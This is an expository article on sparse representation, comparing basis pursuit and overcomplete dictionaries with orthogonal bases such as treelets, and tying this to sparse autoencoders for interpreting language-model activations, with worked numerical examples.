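# Overcomplete and orthogonal feature dictionaries: what basis pursuit implies for sparse autoencoders in language models

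## What are orthogonal bases, overcomplete dictionaries and sparse autoencoders?

Orthogonal bases and overcomplete dictionaries are sets of vectors (ordered lists of numbers) used to describe other vectors as weighted sums. An orthogonal basis has exactly as many vectors as there are numbers in each list, all at right angles to one another, and it gives each vector one description. An overcomplete dictionary has more vectors than that, so each vector has many descriptions and a further rule is needed to choose one.

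Statisticians debated whether to use orthogonal bases or overcomplete dictionaries in the 1990s, when basis pursuit, a rule for picking a description from an overcomplete dictionary, appeared. They debated it again in 2008 over treelets, which are orthogonal bases built from the correlations in a data set. Researchers who study language models now face a similar choice. Their sparse autoencoders, small neural networks that break a model's internal activity into parts people can inspect, use overcomplete dictionaries. Any parallel with the 2008 debate is an inference, since the statisticians were writing about tables of correlated measurements, not language models.

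### Bases and their coefficients

A vector of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For (2, 2) and (3, 1), it is 2×3 + 2×1 = 8. When both vectors have length one, the inner product equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A basis is a set of n vectors whose weighted sums produce every vector in the space, each in exactly one way. These weights are called coefficients. A basis is orthonormal if its vectors all have length one and are at right angles to each other.

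Orthonormality makes the coefficients easy to find. If x = c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂ + … + cₙφₙ, then taking the inner product of both sides with φ₁ leaves only c₁ on the right, because φ₁ is at right angles to all the other basis vectors. Each coefficient is therefore the inner product of x with its own basis vector, and no other basis vector affects it. Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001), in *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, give the same fact in matrix form: the inverse of the matrix whose columns are the basis vectors is its transpose.

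If the basis vectors are not at right angles, the inner product of a vector with a basis vector generally doesn't equal its coefficient. For example, in the basis a = (1, 0) and u = (0.71, 0.71), the vector (3, 1) is 2a + 1.41u. The coefficient of a is 2, but the inner product of (3, 1) with a is 3. Replacing u with b = (0, 1) changes the coefficient of a to 3, so the coefficient depends on the other vector in the basis as well as on a.

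### More atoms than dimensions

Chen and colleagues, borrowing terms from signal processing, call the set of building blocks a dictionary and each building block an atom. A dictionary with more than n atoms is overcomplete. Together, a, b and u form an overcomplete dictionary for the plane, in which (2, 2) can be written as 2a + 2b, 2.83u, a + b + 1.41u, or infinitely many other mixtures. The representation is ambiguous because some atoms are weighted sums of others, as u is of a and b.

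Inner products no longer work as coefficients either. The inner products of (2, 2) with the three atoms are 2, 2 and 2.83, and adding up the atoms with these weights gives (4, 4), twice the original vector. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish analysis (taking inner products with the atoms) from synthesis (building the vector out of them). In an orthonormal basis, both use the same numbers.

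The usual way to choose among descriptions is to prefer a sparse one, with few non-zero coefficients. The number of non-zero coefficients is called L0. The description 2.83u has an L0 of 1, while the one using the basis of a and b has an L0 of 2. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) point out in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* that finding the sparsest description generally means trying combinations of atoms one by one, which soon becomes impractical. A common substitute for L0 is the L1 sum, the total of the coefficients' absolute values. The three descriptions of (2, 2) have L1 sums of 4, 2.83 and 3.41, so here the sparsest description also has the smallest L1 sum. Basis pursuit finds the exact description with the smallest L1 sum. When the description need only be approximate, the L1 sum can be multiplied by a weight and added to a measure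 of error, and this added term is called an L1 penalty.

How well such substitutes work depends partly on how much the atoms overlap. Donoho and colleagues measure this by the dictionary's coherence, which is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms of unit length. It is zero for an orthonormal basis and 0.71 for a, b and u. An overcomplete dictionary always has coherence above zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a lower limit called the Welch bound. Among m unit vectors in n dimensions, with m greater than n, some pair has an absolute inner product of at least √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))). For three atoms in the plane the limit is 0.5, and three directions spaced 120 degrees apart reach it.

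### Activations and the superposition hypothesis

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it computes a vector called an activation for every token, and later layers use that vector as input. The 2B version of Gemma 2, a small open model, has 26 layers, and each activation has 2,304 numbers (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, *Gemma 2*, 2024). Interpretability researchers want to know which properties of the text an activation represents, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. They call these properties features.

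The individual coordinates, or neurons, are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that web browsers send to servers) and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron that responds to unrelated inputs polysemantic.

Polysemantic neurons alone do not show that an overcomplete dictionary is needed. Shi and colleagues give a counterexample in which two features, each aligned with one of two neurons, are rotated together by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the feature directions are still orthogonal and no information is lost. If this were the only cause of polysemanticity in language models, a well-chosen orthonormal basis would be enough to separate the features.

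The superposition hypothesis gives a reason to go further. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly orthogonal. A space of n dimensions has room for just n mutually orthogonal directions, but if cosines up to some small fixed value are acceptable, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with n. Random directions are enough, because the typical cosine between them shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With 2,304 dimensions, that cosine is about 1/48, which corresponds to an angle within a degree or two of 90. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) relies on this property of random directions to generate artificial features.

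Features in an overcomplete dictionary interfere with each other because their directions cannot all be orthogonal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five features in a plane, whose directions form a regular pentagon. When two neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, the inner product of their sum with the first direction is 1.31, because the second direction lies 72 degrees away and contributes its cosine, 0.31.

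A network can do this with little error if features are rarely active together. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features share a single number, one as +1 and the other as −1, and each is present with probability p. Positive values are read as the first feature and negative values as the second. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero, so the expected squared error is 2p². If the network instead stores only the first feature and always treats the second as absent, the expected squared error is p. Sharing gives a smaller error whenever p is below one half, and the error is fifty times smaller when p is 0.01.

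Elhage and colleagues observed this trade in small networks trained to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always active, the networks represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% they represented all five as a pentagon. This is good evidence that superposition can arise in training, but it comes from toy networks whose features the experimenters chose, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much would generalise to real networks.

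*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the assumptions that motivate sparse autoencoders as three conditions: the dictionary underlying an activation has far more directions than the activation has dimensions, any two directions overlap only slightly, and only a few are in use at once. If all three hold, finding the features in an activation amounts to finding a sparse description of it in an overcomplete dictionary, although the dictionary is not known beforehand.

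### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, learns the dictionary and a way of using it together, from a large collection of activations. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion. For an activation x, the computation runs as follows:

1. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix E and adds a constant vector b, which gives one number for each of the m units.
2. An activation function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. The result is the list of coefficients, z = σ(Ex + b).
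3. The decoder multiplies each coefficient by that unit's direction, adds everything up with a constant vector c, and so produces the reconstruction x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + c.

The directions d₁ to d_m are the atoms of the dictionary. Each unit, with its encoder weights and decoder direction, is called a latent. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses this term to distinguish what the autoencoder has learned from the features that the language model is supposed to represent. Whether a given latent matches a feature has to be tested.

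Training adjusts all the weights to make a loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, such as the L1 sum of the coefficients, and λ sets how much accuracy training gives up for sparsity. Some versions enforce sparsity through the activation function instead and need no such penalty. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) keeps the dictionary directions at a fixed length, because training could otherwise lower the L1 sum by lengthening the directions and shrinking the coefficients to match, without making anything sparser.

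Four activation functions are in common use:

| Function | What it does to the encoder's numbers | How many latents stay active |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Sets negative values to zero | Varies; an L1 penalty keeps the number low |
| TopK | Keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero | At most K for every activation |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the K × B largest across a batch of B activations | K on average, more for some activations than for others |
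| JumpReLU | Sets values below a learned threshold to zero, with a separate threshold for each latent | Varies; Gemma Scope adds a penalty on the L0 count |

The later designs are partly a response to a defect of the L1 penalty. It penalizes the size of a coefficient as well as its presence, so it shrinks even the coefficients that should be there. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note this in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. TopK and JumpReLU more fully separate the choice of which latents are active from the estimate of how strongly they are active.

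An SAE finds its coefficients in one pass through the encoder, without searching over combinations of atoms. Bricken and colleagues preferred this to more powerful methods of finding sparse descriptions because it scales to very large data sets. They also worried that a stronger method might extract features that the language model could not, since the model's layers are about as simple as the encoder.

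The dictionaries are large. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 directions for a layer of 512 neurons. In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, or about 28 latents for each of the layer's 2,304 dimensions. They set the average number of active latents between 25 and 130. By the Welch bound, a dictionary of that size must have a coherence of at least about 0.02. Lieberum and colleagues released SAEs of the same width for every layer of Gemma-2-2B, and SAEs with about a million latents for three of its layers.

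### How a person reads a latent

People can't tell what a latent represents by reading the 2,304 numbers that make up its direction. To interpret it, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model, collects the passages where the latent's coefficient is highest, and looks for what they have in common. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one example whose top passages mention Byzantine art, Constantinople and the Eastern Roman Empire, in French and Spanish as well as English. The natural label is "Byzantine Empire". Tens of thousands of latents are too many to label by hand, so researchers have language models write the labels and score each label by how well it predicts where its latent is active.

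A label based only on a latent's strongest examples is weak evidence by the standards that Lamsiyah and colleagues set out. The label should also predict what the latent does on new passages, including ones where it should stay at zero. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, found a latent in a small language model that was active almost entirely on apostrophes. Removing its contribution lowered the prediction of "s" as the next token more than that of any other token. But the latent was inactive on many apostrophes, and two other latents covered cases such as "I'll" and "don't". Someone who labelled the first latent "apostrophes" after seeing only its top passages would wrongly take its zeros to mean that no apostrophe was there.

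In an orthonormal basis, each coefficient is the inner product of the signal with one atom, so it doesn't depend on the other atoms. An SAE's latents are trained together, and what each one represents depends on what the others represent. Redundancy does allow shorter descriptions. At a typical setting, 70 active latents approximate 2,304 numbers. That may be enough for compression, where nobody has to look at individual coefficients. But someone trying to understand a language model has to look at them one by one, and the question is how much harder redundancy makes this.

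## What does basis pursuit gain by giving up orthogonality?

Without the orthogonality constraint, basis pursuit can represent some signals with fewer atoms and separate components that an orthonormal basis would blur together. However, it needs more computation, and each coefficient depends on which other atoms are in the dictionary. Chen and colleagues made the case for it in the 1990s, mainly with short artificial signals whose true components they knew.

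The signals were sequences of measurements over time, such as a fraction of a second of sound. An atom is a waveform with a known shape, such as a spike lasting one sample, a steady sinusoid, or a wavelet (a brief wave with a particular position and length). Spikes describe clicks in few terms and sinusoids describe tones in few terms, but neither set alone can describe a recording of both in few terms. Combining the two sets gives an overcomplete dictionary. Mallat (2009), in *Sparse Representations*, compares this to natural language, where a richer dictionary allows shorter and more precise sentences but makes choosing the words harder.

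### Minimising the L1 sum

For a signal x and atoms φ₁ to φ_m, basis pursuit solves this problem:

minimise |c₁| + |c₂| + … + |c_m|, subject to c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂ + … + c_mφ_m = x

For example, suppose a dictionary contains the atoms a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and u = (0.71, 0.71). Basis pursuit represents (1, 1) as 1.41u because this gives the coefficients an L1 norm of 1.41, compared with 2 for a + b.

*An approximation tour*, a set of lecture slides on Mallat's 1999 textbook, gives two reasons for minimising the L1 sum. Doing so discourages spreading a signal over many atoms, and also discourages using atoms that cancel each other out, because cancelling takes larger coefficients. For example, if the atoms are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and u = (1, 1)/√2, the signal (1, 0) equals both a and √2u − b, but the L1 sum is 1 for the first and about 2.41 for the second.

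The absolute values make the problem awkward to solve directly, but a standard trick gets rid of them. Write each coefficient as cᵢ = pᵢ − qᵢ, where neither number is negative. The problem becomes:

minimise Σ(pᵢ + qᵢ), subject to Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)φᵢ = x and pᵢ, qᵢ ≥ 0

At the minimum, at least one of pᵢ and qᵢ is zero, since otherwise subtracting the same amount from both would lower the total and leave the description unchanged. Their sum therefore equals |cᵢ|. Everything in the problem is now linear, so it is a linear program, and general methods for solving linear programs already existed. The difficulty was the size of the problem, since Chen and colleagues had 212,992 unknowns for a signal of 8,192 samples and a dictionary of wavelet packets (oscillations of limited duration).

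The theory of linear programs also explains the method's name. If a signal of length n can be described exactly, at least one optimal description uses at most n atoms, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. When there are exactly n, they form a basis. Basis pursuit therefore picks a basis from the dictionary for each signal, and the atoms in it need not be orthogonal.

Basis pursuit typically returns exactly n non-zero coefficients, which is no better than an orthonormal basis. It returns fewer only if the signal has a sparser description. Later theorems give conditions on the dictionary's coherence that guarantee basis pursuit will find that description.

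### Noise, the lasso and soft thresholding

An exact description of a noisy signal reproduces the noise as well. For a noisy signal y, Chen and colleagues therefore allow some error and minimise

½‖y − (c₁φ₁ + … + c_mφ_m)‖² + λ(|c₁| + … + |c_m|)

With atoms of unit length, they set λ to σ√(2 log m), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and m is the number of atoms. λ grows with the dictionary because noise is more likely to resemble one of the atoms when there are more of them. The growth is slow. When σ is 1, λ is 3.7 for 1,024 atoms and 4.3 for ten times as many.

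Statisticians call this problem the lasso. Tibshirani (1996) introduced it in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* for regression, where the atoms are columns of measurements and y is the outcome to predict. Tibshirani's version limits the L1 sum instead of penalizing it, but the two forms are equivalent. For every limit, some λ gives the same solution, as Ryan Tibshirani and Wasserman explain in *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*.

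The lasso was designed partly to produce models that people can interpret. In data on men about to have prostate surgery, it kept three of eight clinical measures as predictors of a blood marker and set the coefficients of the other five to zero.

In an orthonormal basis the penalised problem has a simple solution. Let gᵢ be the inner product of y with φᵢ. Changing to an orthonormal basis preserves lengths, so the squared error equals Σ(gᵢ − cᵢ)², and the quantity to minimise becomes

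Σ [½(gᵢ − cᵢ)² + λ|cᵢ|]

Each term contains only one coefficient, so each coefficient has its own separate minimum. If cᵢ is positive, setting the derivative to zero gives cᵢ = gᵢ − λ, which is possible only if gᵢ is larger than λ. The negative case mirrors this, and in between the minimum is at zero. The solution is

cᵢ = sign(gᵢ) · max(|gᵢ| − λ, 0)

This operation is called soft thresholding, and it sets each coefficient independently of the others. With λ = 0.5, inner products of 3, −1 and 0.3 become coefficients of 2.5, −0.5 and 0.

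Thresholding in a well-chosen orthonormal basis can already give sparse descriptions. Mallat describes a photograph of 256 × 256 pixels in a wavelet basis and keeps only the largest sixteenth of the coefficients, unchanged. The squared error is 0.5% of the image's energy (its squared length). The error is 1.4% if he keeps the same number of coefficients but always takes those of the coarsest wavelets, whatever the image.

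If the atoms overlap, the coefficients have to be found together. Tibshirani and Wasserman give a formula for the active ones, meaning those that are not zero:

c_A = (Φ_Aᵀ Φ_A)⁻¹ (Φ_Aᵀ y − λs_A)

The columns of Φ_A are the active atoms, and s_A lists the signs of their coefficients. The matrix Φ_Aᵀ Φ_A contains the inner products between active atoms. When these atoms are orthonormal, this matrix is the identity and the formula reduces to soft thresholding. Otherwise, its inverse makes each coefficient depend on which other atoms are active.

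Tibshirani and Wasserman note that the L1 penalty can make an individual coefficient larger than it would be in an unpenalised fit to the same active atoms. Tibshirani shows that with three or more correlated predictors, a lasso coefficient can even have the opposite sign from its ordinary least-squares estimate.

*Redundant Dictionaries and Pursuit Algorithms* (Mallat, 2009) describes a way to compute the solution by repeating soft thresholding. Each round takes the inner product of every atom with the part of the signal that the current coefficients don't explain, adds a fraction of it to that atom's coefficient, and thresholds the result. An orthonormal basis needs only one round.

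### Three older methods

Chen and colleagues compared basis pursuit with three existing methods. One of them, the method of frames, chooses the exact description with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. A single matrix formula gives the answer, but minimizing squares tends to spread a signal over many atoms. For (1, 1), the method gives 0.5a + 0.5b + 0.71u, whose squared coefficients add up to 1, instead of 1.41u, whose squared coefficient is 2. Chen and colleagues also tried a signal they called Hydrogen, which consisted of a single atom, and the method of frames described it with many.

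Matching pursuit builds a description one atom at a time. It finds the atom whose inner product with the signal is largest in absolute value, subtracts the atom scaled by that inner product, and repeats on the remainder. *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions* (Davis, Mallat and Zhang, 1994) presents it as a practical alternative to finding the optimal description, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. Matching pursuit works perfectly in an orthonormal basis, but when atoms overlap, a bad early choice stays in the description and later steps have to compensate for it. Costa, Fel and colleagues have since used this procedure inside a sparse autoencoder.

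Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad (1993), in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, improved matching pursuit by refitting all the coefficients at each step, which keeps the remainder orthogonal to every atom chosen so far. Refitting still doesn't undo a bad choice. Chen constructed a signal from ten atoms of a 1,024-atom dictionary and tilted the other 1,014 towards the signal. If the signal has unit length, each of those 1,014 has an inner product of 0.45 with it, compared with 0.32 for each of the ten. Orthogonal matching pursuit selects all 1,014 before any of the ten.

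The remaining method, best orthogonal basis, adapts to the signal without giving up orthogonality. Coifman and Wickerhauser (1992), in *Entropy-Based Algorithms for Best Basis Selection*, start from a dictionary that contains many orthonormal bases arranged in a tree. In one of their dictionaries, the top of the tree is a set of sinusoids lasting the whole signal. The next level divides the signal into two halves, each with its own set of shorter sinusoids, and lower levels continue dividing. The search for the best basis runs from the bottom up:

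1. Compute the signal's coefficients in every window at every level, and from these a cost for each window.
2. Compare the total cost of each pair of neighbouring short windows with the cost of the longer window that covers both.
3. Keep the cheaper option and move up a level, until the comparison reaches the top.

Coifman and Wickerhauser favour entropy as the quantity to minimize. If pᵢ is the share of the signal's energy in coefficient i, the entropy is −Σpᵢ log pᵢ. It is zero when one coefficient has all the energy and log k when k coefficients share it equally, so low entropy means that the energy is concentrated in a few coefficients. A signal of eight samples, divided all the way down, has 26 possible bases, and one of 1,024 samples has more than 2⁵¹². But once the coefficients are available, the search takes a number of steps proportional to the length of the signal.

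This speed relies on orthogonality. Every orthonormal basis preserves the signal's energy, so the scores of different bases are comparable without rescaling. Orthogonality also prevents the noise energy in the coefficients from exceeding the noise energy in the signal.

### Carbon, TwinSine and WernerSorrows

Three of Chen and colleagues' test signals show how each method handles overlapping components. Carbon, with 1,024 samples, is the sum of six atoms, which are a spike, a sinusoid, and four wavelet packets that are orthogonal to one another but adjacent in time and frequency. TwinSine, with 256 samples, is the sum of two cosines whose frequencies differ by less than the Rayleigh distance, 2π/n, a traditional limit on telling two frequencies apart. The dictionary used for it samples frequencies four times as finely as a basis would. WernerSorrows, with 1,024 samples, combines sinusoids,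 spikes and several chirps (tones that change in pitch).

| Method | Carbon | TwinSine | WernerSorrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of frames | Used every atom that overlapped any of the six | Gave a broad, oscillating spread of frequencies | Not reported |
| Matching pursuit | Did fairly well on the spike and sinusoid, but made mistakes on the four neighbouring atoms | Chose a frequency between the two, then added a series of corrections | Not reported |
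| Best orthogonal basis | Gave a coarse, distorted picture | Not reported | With entropy, missed all the chirps and spikes; with the L1 sum as its cost, showed some of the structure |
| Basis pursuit | Found all six atoms | Found both frequencies | Gave a clearer picture than best orthogonal basis with either cost |

The spike and the sinusoid in Carbon barely overlap. Mallat's *Redundant Dictionaries* gives the coherence of a dictionary of spikes and sinusoids as 1/√n, which is 0.03 for 1,024 samples. But two atoms that overlap at all can't belong to the same orthonormal basis. Coifman and Wickerhauser's tree of wavelet packets restricts the choice further. The spikes together form the basis at the top of the tree, so a basis that includes one spike includes all 1,024, and the sinusoid must be represented with them too. A basis from lower in the tree suits the sinusoid, but representing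 the spike in it takes many longer waves.

WernerSorrows presents a similar problem because its tones and spikes occur at the same time, and best orthogonal basis must use a single window length for each stretch of the signal. When minimising entropy, it chose sinusoids lasting the whole signal. Orthogonality was only part of the reason, because minimising the L1 sum instead produced a basis that varied over time and revealed some of the structure. Basis pursuit minimises the same L1 sum and did better still, so the difference between the two L1 results is a fairer measure of how much was lost by allowing only orthogonal bases from the tree.

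If the best-orthogonal-basis method also minimizes the L1 sum, basis pursuit never gives a higher sum, because it can choose any orthonormal basis in the dictionary, as well as far more non-orthogonal bases. Chen and colleagues suggest starting the linear program from the best orthogonal basis and replacing its atoms with non-orthogonal ones whenever this lowers the sum.

These tests favour basis pursuit because Carbon's components were all in the dictionary. Chen and colleagues also judged the results mostly by looking at time-frequency diagrams. The tests are good evidence that basis pursuit can find a sparse description where one exists, but they don't show how often ordinary recordings have one. On Gong, an artificial signal in which a sinusoid starts suddenly and then decays, Chen and colleagues call the result only "somewhat more interpretable" than those of matching pursuit and best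 orthogonal basis. Methods of this kind also assume a known, fixed dictionary, as Aharon, Elad and colleagues point out in *K-SVD*, but a sparse autoencoder has to learn its own.

Basis pursuit was usually slower, too. On a workstation of the time, it took 11.7 seconds to decompose Carbon, against about 2.6 for both matching pursuit and best orthogonal basis. WernerSorrows took 158 seconds, compared with less than one second for best orthogonal basis. A precise solution for Gong took about eight hours. Larger dictionaries also make a description longer, because it has to specify which atoms it uses. Naming six atoms takes about 50 bits with a dictionary of 1,024 atoms and about 70 bits with one of 10,240.

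### Similar events and similar descriptions

Redundancy can also make descriptions more consistent. According to *An approximation tour*, orthogonal bases are hard to use for pattern recognition because shifting a signal in time changes its coefficients in complicated ways. A signal of four samples is enough to see this. One orthonormal wavelet basis for such signals, the Haar basis, consists of

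(1, 1, 1, 1)/2, (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2

In the orthogonal Haar basis, the signal (1, −1, 0, 0) has a single non-zero coefficient, 1.41. Delaying it by one sample gives (0, 1, −1, 0), which has three: 1, −0.71 and −0.71. It would be hard to recognise these as the same event from the coefficients. If the shifted atom (0, 1, −1, 0)/√2 is added to the dictionary, the delayed signal also needs only one atom, with the same coefficient of 1.41. Chen and colleagues use a dictionary that contains every wavelet at every position.

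Combining different kinds of atoms can also show which kind suits the data. Chen and colleagues report an experiment in which Huo used a method inspired by basis pursuit to describe an image with both wavelets and edgelets (short line segments). The edgelets carried the parts of the image that people could interpret. This is a single image, but it shows that overcomplete dictionaries have a use beyond compression, because an analyst can compare possible building blocks without choosing one set in advance.

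### What a coefficient means when atoms overlap

Chen and colleagues' distinction between analysis and synthesis matters most for interpreting the coefficients. An analysis coefficient is the signal's inner product with a single atom, while a synthesis coefficient also depends on what the other atoms contribute. Six atoms are enough to synthesize the signal Carbon, but many others have sizeable inner products with it because they overlap with one of the six.

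The vector (1, 0.2) shows how far the two can diverge. Here is what each method gives with the atoms a, b and u:

| | a | b | u | L1 sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis (inner products) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.85 | Not a description |
| Method of frames | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.42 | 1.22 |
| Matching pursuit | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Best orthogonal basis | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Basis pursuit | 0.8 | 0 | 0.28 | 1.08 |

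To derive the last row, let u contribute an amount t to each coordinate. Its coefficient is 1.41t, and a and b supply the remaining 1 − t and 0.2 − t. As t increases from zero, the L1 sum falls, because the coefficients of a and b fall by a total of 2t while that of u rises by only 1.41t. At t = 0.2, the coefficient of b reaches zero. Increasing t further would make it negative and raise the L1 sum.

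Adding u to the dictionary therefore lowers the coefficient of a from 1 to 0.8, even though neither the vector nor a has changed. The description still uses two atoms.

The coefficient of a is the first coordinate in the orthonormal basis, but in the dictionary it is the first coordinate minus the second, provided the first is at least as large as the second and neither is negative. Suppose the first coordinate stays at 1 while the second rises from 0 to 1. The coefficient of a falls from 1 to 0, and someone watching only that coefficient would conclude that whatever a represents had disappeared. If the second coordinate is instead negative, basis pursuit does not use u, and the coefficient of a is again the first coordinate. For example, the coefficients of (1, −0.2) are 1 and −0.2, as in the basis.

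A small L1 sum also doesn't show how a signal arose. If (1, 1) came from two separate causes, one adding a and the other adding b, basis pursuit would still represent it as 1.41u.

Squared coefficients also no longer work as shares of the energy. The energy of (1, 0.2) is 1.04, which in the orthogonal basis divides into 1 for a and 0.04 for b. In the basis pursuit description, the squares are 0.64 for a and 0.08 for u. The missing 0.32 comes from the overlap between the two atoms, so it can't be assigned to either one alone.

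Using the dictionary also changes noise reduction. With λ = 0.1, soft thresholding in the basis reduces each coefficient by 0.1, leaving 0.9 and 0.1. In the dictionary, solving the penalised problem reduces each coefficient by about 0.06, leaving 0.74 for a and 0.22 for u.

Analysis and synthesis are still linked in a simple way. Taking the inner product of a description with one of its unit-length atoms gives

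⟨φᵢ, x⟩ = cᵢ + Σ cⱼ⟨φᵢ, φⱼ⟩, with the sum over all the other atoms j

For (1, 0.2) and atom a, this is 1 = 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.71. The second term is the difference between the coefficient and the one an orthonormal basis containing the same atom would give. Its size is at most the dictionary's coherence times the sum of the other coefficients' absolute values. A coefficient therefore means nearly the same thing as in an orthonormal basis if the atoms barely overlap and that sum is small. If many active atoms overlap with the coefficient's own atom, a reader also needs to know their coefficients to interpret it.

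## What do treelets gain by keeping orthogonality?

The treelet method builds an orthonormal basis for each data set, so each coefficient is an inner product with one basis vector and doesn't depend on the other basis vectors. Each basis vector combines a group of correlated variables, so an analyst can see which variables vary together. Lee, Nadler and Wasserman introduced the method in *Treelets* (2008) and argued that, under a simple model, it finds the right groups from few observations. *The Annals of Applied Statistics* published the paper with six responses, each titled *Discussion of: Treelets*, and the authors replied in *Rejoinder of: Treelets* (2008). Several respondents asked whether the method needed orthogonality. Later work suggests that finding the groups doesn't require it, although it makes the coefficients easier to use one at a time.

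The data are a table in which each row is an observation, such as a patient, and each column is a variable, such as the activity of a gene. Wavelets suit signals whose samples have a natural order, but the columns have none. Principal component analysis (PCA) doesn't need an order. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions form an orthonormal basis, but each one usually involves every variable. Treelets are meant to involve only a few variables each, as wavelets involve only a few samples.

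### Merging two variables at a time

The algorithm compares variables by their correlation, which is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. It then works as follows:

1. Among the variables still available, find the two with the highest correlation.
2. Apply PCA to just these two. This rotates them into two new variables that are uncorrelated with each other. The one with the larger variance is the "sum" and the other is the "difference".
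3. Store the difference, and put the sum back among the available variables.
4. Repeat until only one variable is available, or stop earlier.

For variables x₁ and x₂ with variances V₁ and V₂ and covariance C, the rotation angle θ satisfies tan 2θ = 2C/(V₁ − V₂). The new variables are cos θ · x₁ + sin θ · x₂ and −sin θ · x₁ + cos θ · x₂.

Take three variables with variance 1. The correlation of x₁ and x₂ is 0.8, and each has a correlation of 0.1 with x₃. The first merge joins x₁ and x₂. Their variances are equal, so the angle is 45 degrees:

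s₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and d₁ = (x₂ − x₁)/√2

The variance of s₁ is (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8)/2 = 1.8, and the variance of d₁ is (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8)/2 = 0.2. The algorithm stores d₁ and merges s₁ with x₃. Their covariance is (0.1 + 0.1)/√2 = 0.14, so tan 2θ = 0.28/0.8 and the angle is only 9.7 degrees:

s₂ = 0.99s₁ + 0.17x₃ = 0.70x₁ + 0.70x₂ + 0.17x₃

d₂ = −0.17s₁ + 0.99x₃ = −0.12x₁ − 0.12x₂ + 0.99x₃

Each stage of the process gives a complete set of coordinates:

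| Merges | Coordinates | Variances |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 | s₁, d₁, x₃ | 1.8, 0.2, 1 |
| 2 | s₂, d₁, d₂ | 1.82, 0.2, 0.98 |

Rotations preserve lengths and right angles, so every row comes from an orthonormal basis and its variances add up to 3. A table with p variables has p such bases. To choose one, Lee and colleagues adapt Coifman and Wickerhauser's best-basis method. The analyst decides how many coordinates to keep, and the method picks the basis in which that many coordinates can capture the largest share of the variance. With two coordinates, that share is 67% after no merges and 93% after either one or two merges. Ties go to the basis with fewer merges, so the analyst keeps s₁, which represents the correlated pair, and x₃, the variable on its own.

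Storing the differences can leave some correlation between the coordinates. If x₂ and x₃ had a correlation of 0.3 instead of 0.1, d₁ would have a correlation of 0.32 with x₃. No later step would remove it, because the algorithm never merges a stored difference. Orthogonal basis vectors therefore don't guarantee uncorrelated coefficients.

Murtagh (2008), one of the respondents, doubted that treelets would scale, since a simple version searches all pairs of variables before every merge. Lee and colleagues replied that if only the correlations that change are updated, the method takes about as much computation as ordinary hierarchical clustering. They thought treelets could handle 10,000 variables or more, but might not suit 100,000.

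### Finding groups from few observations

The main theoretical results concern variables that fall into K groups. Each variable equals a hidden factor, shared by its whole group, plus independent noise. Let δ be the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the weakest factor. If the algorithm knows the true correlations, it recovers the groups exactly whenever every correlation between two factors is below

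1/√(1 + 3 · max(δ², δ⁴))

The limit is 0.76 when the noise is half as strong as the weakest factor and 0.5 when the two are equally strong. After p − K merges, the algorithm has one sum per group, in which all the group's variables have equal weight. The stored differences contain only noise.

This condition ensures that variables correlate more strongly within groups than between them. If the noise and the factor are equally strong, two variables from the same group have a correlation of 0.5, while two sums of four such variables each have a correlation of 0.8 because some of the noise cancels out. The first merges are therefore the hardest to get right.

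In practice the algorithm has only sample correlations. Let t be half the gap between the lowest correlation within a group and the highest between groups. As long as every sample correlation is within t of its true value, the algorithm merges the right variables. The chance that a given correlation misses by more than t falls exponentially with the number of observations, n. There are at most p² pairs to compare at each of fewer than p merges, so the total chance of a mistake is at most

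constant × p³ × e^(−cnt²)

where c is another constant. To keep this chance below a fixed level, n has to grow in proportion to log p, and halving the gap makes the required n four times as large. Going from a thousand variables to a million only doubles log p. By contrast, Lee and colleagues cite a result that PCA is consistent only if n grows faster than p. They call their own figure a rough estimate and give no values for the constants, so it can't tell an analyst whether 100 observations are enough for a particular table.

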